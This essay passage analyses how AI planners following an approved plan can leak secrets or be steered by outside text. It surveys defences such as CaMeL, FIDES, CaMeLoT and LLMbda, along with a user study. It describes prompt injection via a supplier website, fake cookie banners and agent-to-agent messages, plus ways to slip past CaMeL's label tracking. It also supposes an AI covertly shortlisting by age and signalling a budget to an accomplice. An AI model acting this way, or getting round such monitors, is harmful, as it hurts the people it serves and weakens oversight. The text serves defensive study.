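Suppose the ceiling is equally likely to be £9,500, £10,000, £10,500, £11,000, £11,500 or £12,000. A fixed choice rule assigns one of the six orders to each ceiling. As McIver and Morgan do for programs, we can measure the leak as the drop in the observer's entropy:

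leak = H(c) − H(c | o),

where c is the ceiling and o the order. H(c) is the observer's uncertainty before seeing the order, log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, and H(c | o) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

If the planner chooses the order independently of the ceiling, the observer learns nothing and the leak is 0 bits. But suppose the planner follows the rule "best match for our budget first". Old price lists suggest that A suits the two lowest ceilings, B the middle two and C the two highest, and the planner asks the remaining suppliers in alphabetical order:

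| Ceiling | Order of requests |
|---|---|
| £9,500 or £10,000 | A, B, C |
| £10,500 or £11,000 | B, A, C |
| £11,500 or £12,000 | C, A, B |

Any of these orders leaves two equally likely ceilings, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The leak is therefore log₂ 6 − 1 = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. This could cost the buyer money. When C receives the first request, it knows that the ceiling is at least £11,500, so it can raise its quote from £10,700 to £11,500 and the plan would still allow the purchase.

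A rule that uses a different order for each ceiling leaks log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, which is all the information about the ceiling. A planner might instead ask C first only if the ceiling is £12,000 and use alphabetical order otherwise. This leaks 0.65 bits on average, the smallest nonzero leak possible under a fixed rule, but one time in six the order reveals the exact ceiling.

| Choice rule | Average leak | Chance of guessing the ceiling after seeing the order |
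|---|---|---|
| Same order for every ceiling | 0 bits | 1 in 6 |
| C first only for the highest ceiling | 0.65 bits | 1 in 3 |
| Best match first | 1.58 bits | 1 in 2 |
| Different order for each ceiling | 2.58 bits | Certain |

There are 6⁶ = 46,656 fixed choice rules. Only 6 of them leak nothing, because the planner uses the same order whatever the ceiling is. Another 720 reveal the ceiling completely, and the rest reveal part of it.

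As before, these counts are not probabilities. The chance of a safe rule depends on whether the planner has any reason to take the ceiling into account. Here it has an ordinary reason, because asking the most promising supplier first may bring in the most useful quote sooner. A planner trying to do the job well can therefore leak more than half of the available information without anyone intending it.

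The person may not have noticed that "in any order" has two meanings. It can mean "pick one order and use it whatever the ceiling is", which allows only the 6 safe rules, or "use any order you like each time", which allows all 46,656. McIver and Morgan point out that the usual models of programs represent two such specifications identically.

### Reading the finished plan

A person who also asks for the concrete plan and approves it still cannot tell from its text how much the order reveals about the ceiling. Suppose the plan is "ask C, then A, then B", and the person knows that the ceiling is £12,000. A planner that always uses this order would produce this plan, and so would one that puts the best match first or one that uses a different order for each ceiling. The order reveals nothing about the ceiling in the first case, narrows it to two values in the second and identifies it exactly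 in the third.

The person learns little from the plan, because reading it eliminates five-sixths of the rules without changing the proportion that are safe. Before reading it, the person faced 46,656 rules, of which 6 were safe, or 1 in 7,776. The plan leaves the 7,776 rules that assign the order C, A, B to a ceiling of £12,000. Only one of those is safe, the rule that always uses C, A, B.

The inspection can still catch an overspend or an unexpected side effect, so it is worth doing for those.

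The person could learn more from the planner's reasons than from the order. "C first, because it best matches our budget" would show that the choice depended on the ceiling, if the explanation is accurate. Drexler suggests that poorly explained plans are good candidates to reject. Ammann wants tools that let people inspect where specific choices came from. To help protect secrets, such a record would need to show which information the planner used for each visible choice, since a plausible justification written afterwards could leave out the ceiling.

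### Whether the leak matters in practice

Even if the plan runs only once, an observer who knows the best-match rule can rule out four of the six ceilings from a single order. The other executions matter even if they never happen, because the observer can work out what the planner would have done with another ceiling.

A planner can also leak information without intending to. In this example, a planner that wanted to signal the ceiling to an accomplice could use all 2.58 bits, while one that only wanted a good quote quickly would still leak 1.58 bits.

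A more serious objection is that the observer may not know the rule. If a supplier considered all 46,656 rules equally likely, every order would be equally likely for every ceiling, so a single order would reveal nothing about the ceiling. The unknown rule would protect the ceiling in the same way as the hidden bit k in the earlier encryption example.

Real observers can make better guesses than that. Suppose a supplier thinks there is a 50% chance that the planner puts the best match first and a 50% chance that it always uses alphabetical order. The average leak is then 0.58 bits. If the supplier sees the order C, A, B, it knows which rule the planner uses and that the ceiling is one of the top two, because an alphabetical planner would never ask C first.

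The supplier may also be able to find out the rule. If the planner is a commercial product, the supplier can buy access to it, enter invented ceilings and record the orders. Past purchases whose budgets later became public would also help. McIver and Morgan assume that the observer has a copy of the program. They therefore consider even "set h to 0" insecure, because anyone who has read the program knows the new value of h, even though the old one is gone. This assumption is plausible for an AI planner that many customers use.

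The last objection is that the number of visible options limits the leak. This is correct and useful. If the ceiling could be any whole number of pounds from £9,001 to £12,000, the observer would start with 11.6 bits of uncertainty, and the order of three requests could remove at most 2.58 of them. But the limit grows quickly with the number of suppliers. Ten suppliers can be put in 3,628,800 orders, enough for 21.8 bits. A real plan also leaves open the wording and timing of messages, which adds options.

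Small leaks can accumulate too. McIver and Morgan describe a file system in which ordinary users can't create a file if a secret file already has the same name. The error message reveals only whether one particular name is in use, but a user can keep trying names. A single bit may also be all that matters, as when the secret is whether a company is about to cut jobs.

### Fairness and outside influence

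The argument also applies to concerns other than secrecy. Suppose an AI system has to shortlist three of twelve qualified job applicants, six of whom are under 40. A manager approves the plan "shortlist any three qualified applicants". The system chooses three people under 40 because it expects them to accept lower salaries. The shortlist satisfies the plan because everyone on it is qualified.

The shortlist alone doesn't prove that age played a part. Of the 220 possible shortlists, 20 contain only people under 40, so a fair random draw would produce such a list once in eleven times. Proof would require knowing whether the system would have chosen the same people if their ages had been different. The harm to older applicants, who lose their chance, doesn't depend on anyone finding out how the system chose.

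The abstract plan allowed every shortlist whatever the applicants' ages, which might have reassured the manager. That guarantee is not subset-closed, so the system's choices can break it. Refinement does preserve the requirement that changing only the ages never changes the shortlist, but the approved plan doesn't meet this requirement because it permits different shortlists for the same applications. A manager who applied this stricter test would have had to ask for a selection rule before approving the plan.

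Outside text can also steer a choice. Suppose the ceiling is £10,000, A quotes £9,200 and B quotes £9,800. B's website has a sentence addressed to AI purchasing systems saying that B is the preferred supplier for this type of equipment. The planner reads it and buys from B, so the buyer pays £600 more than necessary. The purchase is within the ceiling, and the approved plan permits it.

This is a problem of *integrity*, meaning protection against improper influence. It has the same structure as secrecy, with the outside text in place of the secret and the purchase in place of what the observer sees. The abstract plan allowed either purchase regardless of the text on B's website, but the concrete choice depended on that text. Approval still limited the damage, because a planner that keeps to the plan cannot spend more than £10,000, whatever the text.

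The two problems can combine. C could publish the instruction "contact us first if your budget is above £11,000". If the planner follows it, C learns from the order of the requests whether the ceiling is one of the top two. C wrote the choice rule, so it doesn't have to discover it. With a longer instruction that assigned a different order to each ceiling, C could learn all 2.58 bits, and the person would still have approved every resulting execution.

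### What an approver can do

The two general repairs from the theory, removing visible choices and restricting refinement, suggest several practical measures. The table compares these measures for the supplier plan.

| Measure | Leak from the order | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix one order for every ceiling | 0 bits | The planner can't adapt the order | The order already reflects the ceiling |
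| Choose without access to the ceiling | 0 bits | The order can't suit the budget | Other information gives the ceiling away |
| Draw the order at random | 0 bits | No useful ordering at all | The planner draws again until it likes the result |
| Rerun the planner with other ceilings | 0 bits if a fixed rule gives the same order for all six | Six planning runs instead of one | There are too many possible secrets to try |
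| Allow only two orders | At most 1 bit | Less freedom | Several small leaks add up |

The simplest measure is to fix the order, but the person needs an order that they would use for every ceiling, such as alphabetical order. If the planner reads the ceiling, proposes "C, A, B" and gets approval for that order, the ceiling has already influenced the choice. The person could also have the system send all three requests at once, if the portal allows it, so that there is no order to see. But somebody has to find all the visible choices in advance, which took considerable work even for the seL4 kernel. The system may also have to stop and ask if A's website is down.

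Keeping the ceiling from the part of the system that chooses the order allows more flexibility, because that part can still take opening hours or past response times into account. One way to do this with an existing planner is to give it the same invented ceiling every time it chooses an order, and the real one only when it chooses a supplier. However, the planner may still infer the real ceiling from last year's budget or from a phrase like "top-of-the-range equipment" in the task description. The measure also doesn't protect a secret that only a hidden choice masks, as with the bit k.

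An open agency seems well suited to this measure because it already gives planning, criticism and action to different components, but the selection step can reintroduce the leak. Suppose a model that doesn't know the ceiling proposes six plans, one for each order, and a critic that knows the ceiling selects the best one. The critic's selection is now the choice rule, and it can leak up to 2.58 bits. A human approver who knows the ceiling and picks from the list can leak just as much. Whoever selects among options that an observer can tell apart has to do so without using the secret.

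A random draw protects the ceiling even if the observer knows exactly how it works, but the draw has to be final. If the planner may draw once more whenever the best match doesn't come first, the order leaks about 0.15 bits, and unlimited redraws would always put the best match first. In the draft, davidad suggests taking randomness from a verifiable public source such as drand when choosing between bargaining solutions. The supplier plan could do the same, with the person specifying in advance which public random number to use and how to turn it into an order. Anyone could later check that the system had complied. The suppliers could see the number too, but this wouldn't matter because the number is unrelated to the ceiling.

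Drawing a shortlist at random from the qualified applicants removes the influence of age, but it also removes any preference for the better candidates. Choosing a supplier at random would prevent B's website from influencing the purchase, but the buyer would sometimes pay B's higher price. "Buy from the cheapest supplier" is a better rule for the purchase. The system has to read the quotes, which are also outside text, but it would use only the prices.

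Rerunning the planner is useful when the person can't control what information it has. They change only the ceiling and check whether the order changes. Clarkson and Schneider describe the formal version of this test, called *self-composition*. It combines a program with a copy of itself whose variables have new names. One then proves that if the two copies' visible values match at the start, their final visible values also match, whatever their secrets are. This turns a requirement on two executions into an ordinary trace property of the combined program. Clarkson and Schneider prove that combining k copies works for every safety hyperproperty whose violations show in at most k executions, but this result doesn't cover generalized noninterference.

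A proof would cover every possible secret, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that such guarantees are currently very laborious even for relatively simple properties of software. Test runs are easier but less reliable. If the person tried one altered ceiling, picked at random from the other five, they would detect the best-match rule four times out of five, and the rule that treats only the highest ceiling differently one time in three. Trying all six ceilings would expose both. If the planner makes random choices of its own, two runs may differ even with the same ceiling, so the person would need many runs with each ceiling to compare how often each order occurs. They would test the shortlist in the same way by changing the applicants' ages, and the purchase by changing the text on B's website.

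Limiting the number of options makes sense for choices that have to depend on the secret, such as a public purchase that the ceiling might rule out. If the planner may use only two orders, the observer's chance of guessing the ceiling rises from 1 in 6 to at most 1 in 3. But the person has to apply the limit to the whole plan, because three separate choices with two options each have eight possible combinations, enough to identify any of the six ceilings.

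## AI agents that show a plan before acting

Several AI agents already show people a plan for approval before changing anything. Such an agent can fail the approver in two ways. It can break a trace property by doing something the plan excludes, such as deleting a file that was supposed to be kept. It can also leak a secret while following the plan, if the secret determines the order of its actions, as in the supplier example. So far, researchers have mainly tested for and built safeguards against the first failure.

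### What users approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent in this mode reads files, runs shell commands to explore and writes a plan, but normally can't edit the source code until the user approves the plan. The user can change the plan, send it back or approve it. When approving it, the user chooses either to review every edit manually or to let the agent work in auto mode, without routine prompts, while a second model, the classifier, reviews its actions.

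The classifier blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to result from hostile content the agent has read. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions, so the agent settles most open choices itself. Anthropic recommends auto mode for tasks where the user trusts the general direction, but warns that it doesn't guarantee safety.

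Other coding agents have similar modes. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes an agent that explores the code and drafts a plan before editing anything. xAI recommends this for tasks with unclear requirements or ambiguous architecture, which are also the tasks that leave an agent the most to decide. Snowflake's agent, described in *Agent mode and Plan mode*, can only read while it plans, but in agent mode it can edit files, run shell commands, change databases and commit code.

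Suppose a user approves the plan "show an error message when a login fails". The agent writes one message for a wrong password and another for an unknown email address. Every failed login produces an error message, as planned, but an outsider can discover who has an account by trying addresses. A user who reviews the edits could notice this because the code, unlike the finished supplier plan, shows the rule for choosing between the messages. A user who chose auto mode may never read the code.

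The agent also starts exploring before the user has approved anything. If one of its exploratory commands contacts an outside server, whoever runs that server can already see the request.

Microsoft's Magentic-UI, which isn't limited to coding, lets the user and the agent agree on a plan in an editor before the agent takes any action (*Magentic-UI*, 2025). Its designers expect that people can then monitor the agent less closely, but agreeing on a plan doesn't ensure that the agent follows it.

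### Whether people notice a faulty plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people recruited online, who each worked through six everyday tasks with an AI agent. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than those available in late 2026, and acted only in a simulation. The four groups of participants differed in whether they could edit the plan and whether they could check and correct each action.

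The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 and asked participants whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. Three of the six original plans had faults. The table covers the 63 participants who could neither edit the plan nor correct the actions. The trust percentages are calculated from the study's calibrated trust scores, in which participants were right if they trusted a good plan or distrusted a faulty one.

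| Task | Plan rating | Participants who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Change some alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of participants trusted the faulty plans and 87% trusted the good ones, so plan quality made almost no difference to trust. The clearest failure was the currency task, whose plan put both exchanges into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so the plan never succeeded. The tutorial had explained this rule, but it was specific to this system and easy to overlook. The credit card task is weaker evidence against the participants, because the agent usually got the right result despite the plan's faults.

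The plan for the trip to Japan was good, but the agent almost always got the task wrong because it tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among participants who could check each action but not edit the plan, the success rate was 23%. Across the study, the agent produced wrong results for 235 of the 717 tasks in which the plan had the top rating. In nearly half of those cases, it chose the right type of action but filled in a wrong detail. Participants could therefore infer little from even a good abstract plan about whether the agent would complete it correctly.

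Letting people edit the plans had mixed effects. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Success on the currency task rose from 0 to between 10% and 13%, but people also damaged good plans, and the average plan rating fell from 3.8 to 3.6 or 3.7. The overall success rate was 47% for those who could only edit plans, 56% for those who could also correct actions and 54% for those who could do neither, with no significant overall difference between the groups. Participants with more control found the work more demanding and were less confident about the parts they controlled.

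The researchers suggest showing each step of the plan alongside the action the agent expects to take. This could expose a wrong itinerary before the agent books it. The study didn't test whether people notice when an agent's choices depend on a secret.

### A program written from the request alone

Other researchers want to enforce the plan automatically instead of relying on a person to notice problems. Their main concern is *prompt injection*, in which an agent reads an email or website and mistakes text in it for an instruction. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, tries to prevent this through the design of the whole system instead of training a model to recognize attacks. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

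1. A privileged language model reads the user's request, but no untrusted content, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools it names, for example to read or send messages.
3. If the program needs information from untrusted text, a second, quarantined model extracts it. This model has no access to tools, and the first model never sees its answers.
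4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and tracks those labels as the program uses the value.
5. Before every tool call, a policy checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

In one example, the program reads the messages in a chat channel, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob the time of a meeting. An attacker who can post in the channel can't add a new action to the program, but could replace Bob's address with another one. The address has an untrusted label, so a policy that accepts only trusted recipients blocks the message, even when nobody has attacked the channel and the address is correct.

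In the supplier example, CaMeL fixes which actions the program can take, so B's website can't make the agent sign a maintenance contract. The website can still affect values, such as the quarantined model's answer to "which supplier is best for us?". A suitable policy would block any purchase based on that answer.

Such protection can also stop agents from completing tasks when there is no attack. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 attack-free tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, travel, office work and Slack messages. CaMeL completed 49, and its policies blocked 26. In the other 22, the program didn't do what the user had asked. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on the policies halves the number of tasks CaMeL completes in the banking part of the benchmark.

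*ACE* (2025) describes a system that resembles refinement more closely. One planner uses only the trusted request to write a plan with abstract apps, such as "a payment service". Before anything runs, a second planner matches these with installed apps, within the constraints of the abstract plan. Data that the apps return later therefore can't affect which apps the agent uses. The second planner considers each pair of abstract and installed apps separately.

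### Leaks in CaMeL's tracking

CaMeL is also designed to stop a program from revealing secrets through its actions. Suppose a program sends an email only if an account balance exceeds a threshold. Even if the email doesn't contain the balance, its arrival reveals that the balance is above the threshold. CaMeL tracks which conditions led to each action, so it blocks the email.

Garby and colleagues show that a less direct version gets through. It uses two variables, *rich* and *tmp*, which are both true at the start:

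1. If the balance is above the threshold, set *tmp* to false.
2. If *tmp* is still true, set *rich* to false.
3. If *rich* is true, send the email.

When the balance is high, the program skips the assignment in the second step. CaMeL adds a secret label only to variables that the program changes, so *rich* keeps its public label and the email goes out. When the balance is low, the program sends nothing, so an outsider can learn the same fact as before. CaMeL misses this leak because it tracks only the execution that happens, and the leak also depends on what the skipped assignment would have done.

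The second leak is outside the part of CaMeL that tracks information. Whether a policy blocks a program may depend on a secret, and an ordinary Python loop can retry a blocked program. Each attempt reveals at most one bit, but repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret.

An outsider can't easily exploit either leak, because CaMeL keeps outside text away from the model that writes the program. But that model could accidentally write a program that leaks. CaMeL has no theorem that rules this out, and according to Garby and colleagues, its creators call formalizing CaMeL crucial future work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing its Python-based language with one designed for security, because features such as exceptions make it hard to give strong guarantees about information flow.

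### Deciding one step at a time

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planning model choose each action after seeing the results of earlier ones. FIDES labels each piece of data by whether it is trusted and who may read it. If a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES hides the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents.

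The researchers give two basic policies. The first allows an action with significant consequences only if all the information it depends on is trusted. The second allows the agent to send data only if every recipient may read it. The second policy can't stop an injected instruction from triggering an action, but it limits what data the action can leak.

If the planning model needs information from hidden data, it can query a quarantined model that answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A policy may then accept the answer even if the data is untrusted, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. But two such answers would be enough for B's website to control which of the three suppliers the agent buys from. Garby and colleagues note that FIDES's own evaluation didn't use this exception.

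With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo. It also completed 8% more tasks on average with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, than a basic planner under the same kind of enforcement. With enforcement off, it completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner. These results show that FIDES prevents attackers from making an agent do things the user never asked for, but not whether the agent's legitimate actions depend on a secret.

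### Why the order of requests can still leak

FIDES aims for a guarantee called *explicit secrecy*. Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of the stored data that look the same to an observer, written d₁ ~ d₂. Let g be the combined effect of the actions the agent took when it started from d₁. Explicit secrecy requires that

d₁ ~ d₂ implies g(d₁) ~ g(d₂).

The same actions must therefore have the same visible effect whatever the secret is. The definition doesn't cover whether the agent would have taken different actions with a different secret.

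Under the supplier plan's rule "best match first", an agent with a ceiling of £10,000 asks A, B and C in that order. Those three requests would look the same with any ceiling, so the execution satisfies explicit secrecy. With a ceiling of £12,000, the agent asks C, A and B, and this execution also satisfies explicit secrecy. But the rule still leaks information about the ceiling, because the order of the requests depends on it.

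If each trace records the agent's actions, explicit secrecy is a trace property, so a monitor can enforce it during a run. But the monitor can't rule out that the agent's rule for choosing actions depends on a secret.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees the sequence of tool calls may still learn a limited amount from the agent's decisions, and that their model does not cover timing or the length of network packets. They consider full noninterference too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid the agent from doing anything publicly visible after using a tool that may read secret data.

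The buyer's protection in practice depends on where the ceiling is. If it is in the user's request, the model can read it before choosing the order. FIDES treats user messages as public unless someone changes the label, so its policy does not block an order chosen this way. In CaMeL, the privileged model reads the ceiling and can then write a program that always asks C first. The program contains no condition that depends on the ceiling, so the interpreter cannot detect that the ceiling influenced the order.

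If the ceiling is instead in a file labelled confidential, FIDES hides it in a variable, and a model that never opens the variable can't use the ceiling to choose the order. If the model opens the variable, FIDES treats any text the model writes afterwards as confidential too and stops it from sending that text to suppliers. But the model may already have the suppliers' addresses in public variables. The confidentiality policy checks only the labels of the data being sent, so the model could pass those variables to the quote-request tool in an order based on the ceiling.

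*SPA* (2026) describes a stricter check, which combines the labels of everything the planning model has seen and compares the result with the policy before each tool call. This would close the gap, but the agent couldn't contact the suppliers after reading the ceiling. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) warns that an agent's combined label can quickly become too restrictive. The policies it describes always permit actions that count as inconsequential. If requesting a quote counted as inconsequential, those policies wouldn't restrict the order at all.

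*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) presents FlowSeal, which focuses on private data leaking from agents. The paper describes FlowSeal's tracking as lightweight and applied at the level of tool calls. This tracking suits leaks in which an agent puts private data into a message. To detect a leak through the order of messages, FlowSeal would also have to track why the agent made each call.

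### Checking the whole program first

CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time. An agent that is supposed to close every incident ticket it opens could pass all those checks and still leave a ticket open. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks the whole program before it runs.

CaMeLoT translates the program into a finite set of states and possible steps. A *model checker*, a tool that searches all paths through these states, then looks for violations of the requirements. One requirement is that the agent must get approval before it isolates a computer from the network. If the model checker finds a path on which the agent does this without approval, CaMeLoT sends that path back to the privileged model and prompts it to repair the program.

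Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeLoT and a simplified version of CaMeL on seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent. CaMeLoT caught all seven and CaMeL caught one, as expected, because they designed the tests to go beyond what CaMeL's policies can express. In another test, the user told the agent that time was short and to skip the approval. CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan, while CaMeL did not flag it.

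CaMeLoT can also derive requirements from the user's request, which reduces how much a person has to specify. It identified exactly the right set of required actions for 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. However, it can't derive a requirement this way if the user never mentioned it.

Most of these requirements concern single executions, so they hold however the agent settles the remaining choices, as long as the model includes every possible execution. To include them all, CaMeLoT ignores the program's conditions and assumes that either branch of an if-statement could run. The model may therefore contain executions that can't happen, and the researchers accept that this will sometimes block a safe program.

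The same simplification has the opposite effect on requirements that something must remain possible. In one example, the user asks the agent to change a password if it finds suspicious transactions. CaMeLoT checks that changing the password remains possible after the agent looks at the transactions. A program could pass this check even if its condition for changing the password can never be true, because the abstract model omits that condition. As with the cancel button earlier, an option in the abstract model may be missing from the real system.

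CaMeLoT leaves confidentiality mostly to CaMeL, because who may read a value often becomes clear only when the program runs. CaMeLoT's formulas also don't compare two executions with different secrets. They can require the agent to request quotes before it buys, but they can't require the order of those requests to be independent of the ceiling.

### When outside content chooses the branch

Writing the whole program in advance is harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because a window may open in an unexpected place or a cookie banner may appear. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, deal with this by having the privileged model write a program with branches for expected situations. While the program runs, a quarantined model answers questions about the screen, such as "is there a cookie banner?", and the answers determine which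 branch runs next.

On OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Its programs averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 tool calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. About half of each program's steps were fallbacks that didn't execute in a given run. Anyone approving such a program would have to check many executions that never happen.

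An attacker can't add actions to the program but may be able to influence which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In one attack, an advertisement contains a fake cookie banner. The program has a step for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicks the advertisement and ends up on the attacker's website. In another, the attacker changes the pixels of an advertisement so that the quarantined model outputs the wrong place to click, while its explanation still looks plausible.

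The agent follows its program in both attacks. Fixing the program determines which instructions it contains, but outside content can still determine the choices the program leaves until later. The researchers consider two defences, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and consulting a second model. They expect any defence against branch steering to be probabilistic, because the same click might close a banner or open a harmful website, so it has no fixed meaning that a policy could check.

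Systems with several agents have another weak point, even when each agent has its own CaMeL protection. In one task in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the user wants to give two people feedback on their websites, and one of the websites contains an instruction to send somebody a malicious link. The first agent includes text from that website in its message to the second. The second agent treats the whole message as a trusted request and plans accordingly, so the instruction becomes part of the program instead of remaining data.

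In the tests, no attacks succeeded against a version that sends data and instructions between agents through separate channels. However, harmless tasks sometimes failed because the agents had to settle their programs in advance and could communicate only in restricted ways.

### A guarantee that compares executions

LLMbda, a small programming language for AI agents, is the only one of these systems with a proof of noninterference that covers every program written in it, including programs in which a language model writes code and the agent runs it. Roughly, this means that if two inputs differ only in secret data, each visible result has the same probability for both. Unlike observational determinism, this allows visible results to vary at random, which is useful because language models often give different answers to the same prompt. The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer can learn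 from whether the program finishes.

LLMbda labels the agent's conversation with a model as well as individual values. Once the conversation contains a secret, the model's replies are labeled secret too. If the model should choose something without using the secret, the program can prompt it in a separate conversation that doesn't contain the secret. This implements the earlier remedy of choosing the order without access to the ceiling, and the labels record whether the program followed it.

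The proof applies to the interpreter that runs the agent and calls the language model, so it doesn't depend on anyone correctly implementing an abstract design. Garby and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program for verifying mathematical proofs. Developers can make exceptions by explicitly marking untrusted data as trusted, and a second theorem shows that this doesn't weaken the protection of secrets.

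In the banking part of AgentDojo, an agent written in LLMbda resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. With LLMbda's checks always on, the agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policies. This suggests that a stronger guarantee doesn't have to make an agent less useful, but the evidence comes from only one of the benchmark's four areas.

The theorem also depends on correct labels. LLMbda treats unlabelled data as public, so if a user includes the price ceiling in a request and nobody labels the ceiling as secret, the agent may still use it to choose the order of suppliers.
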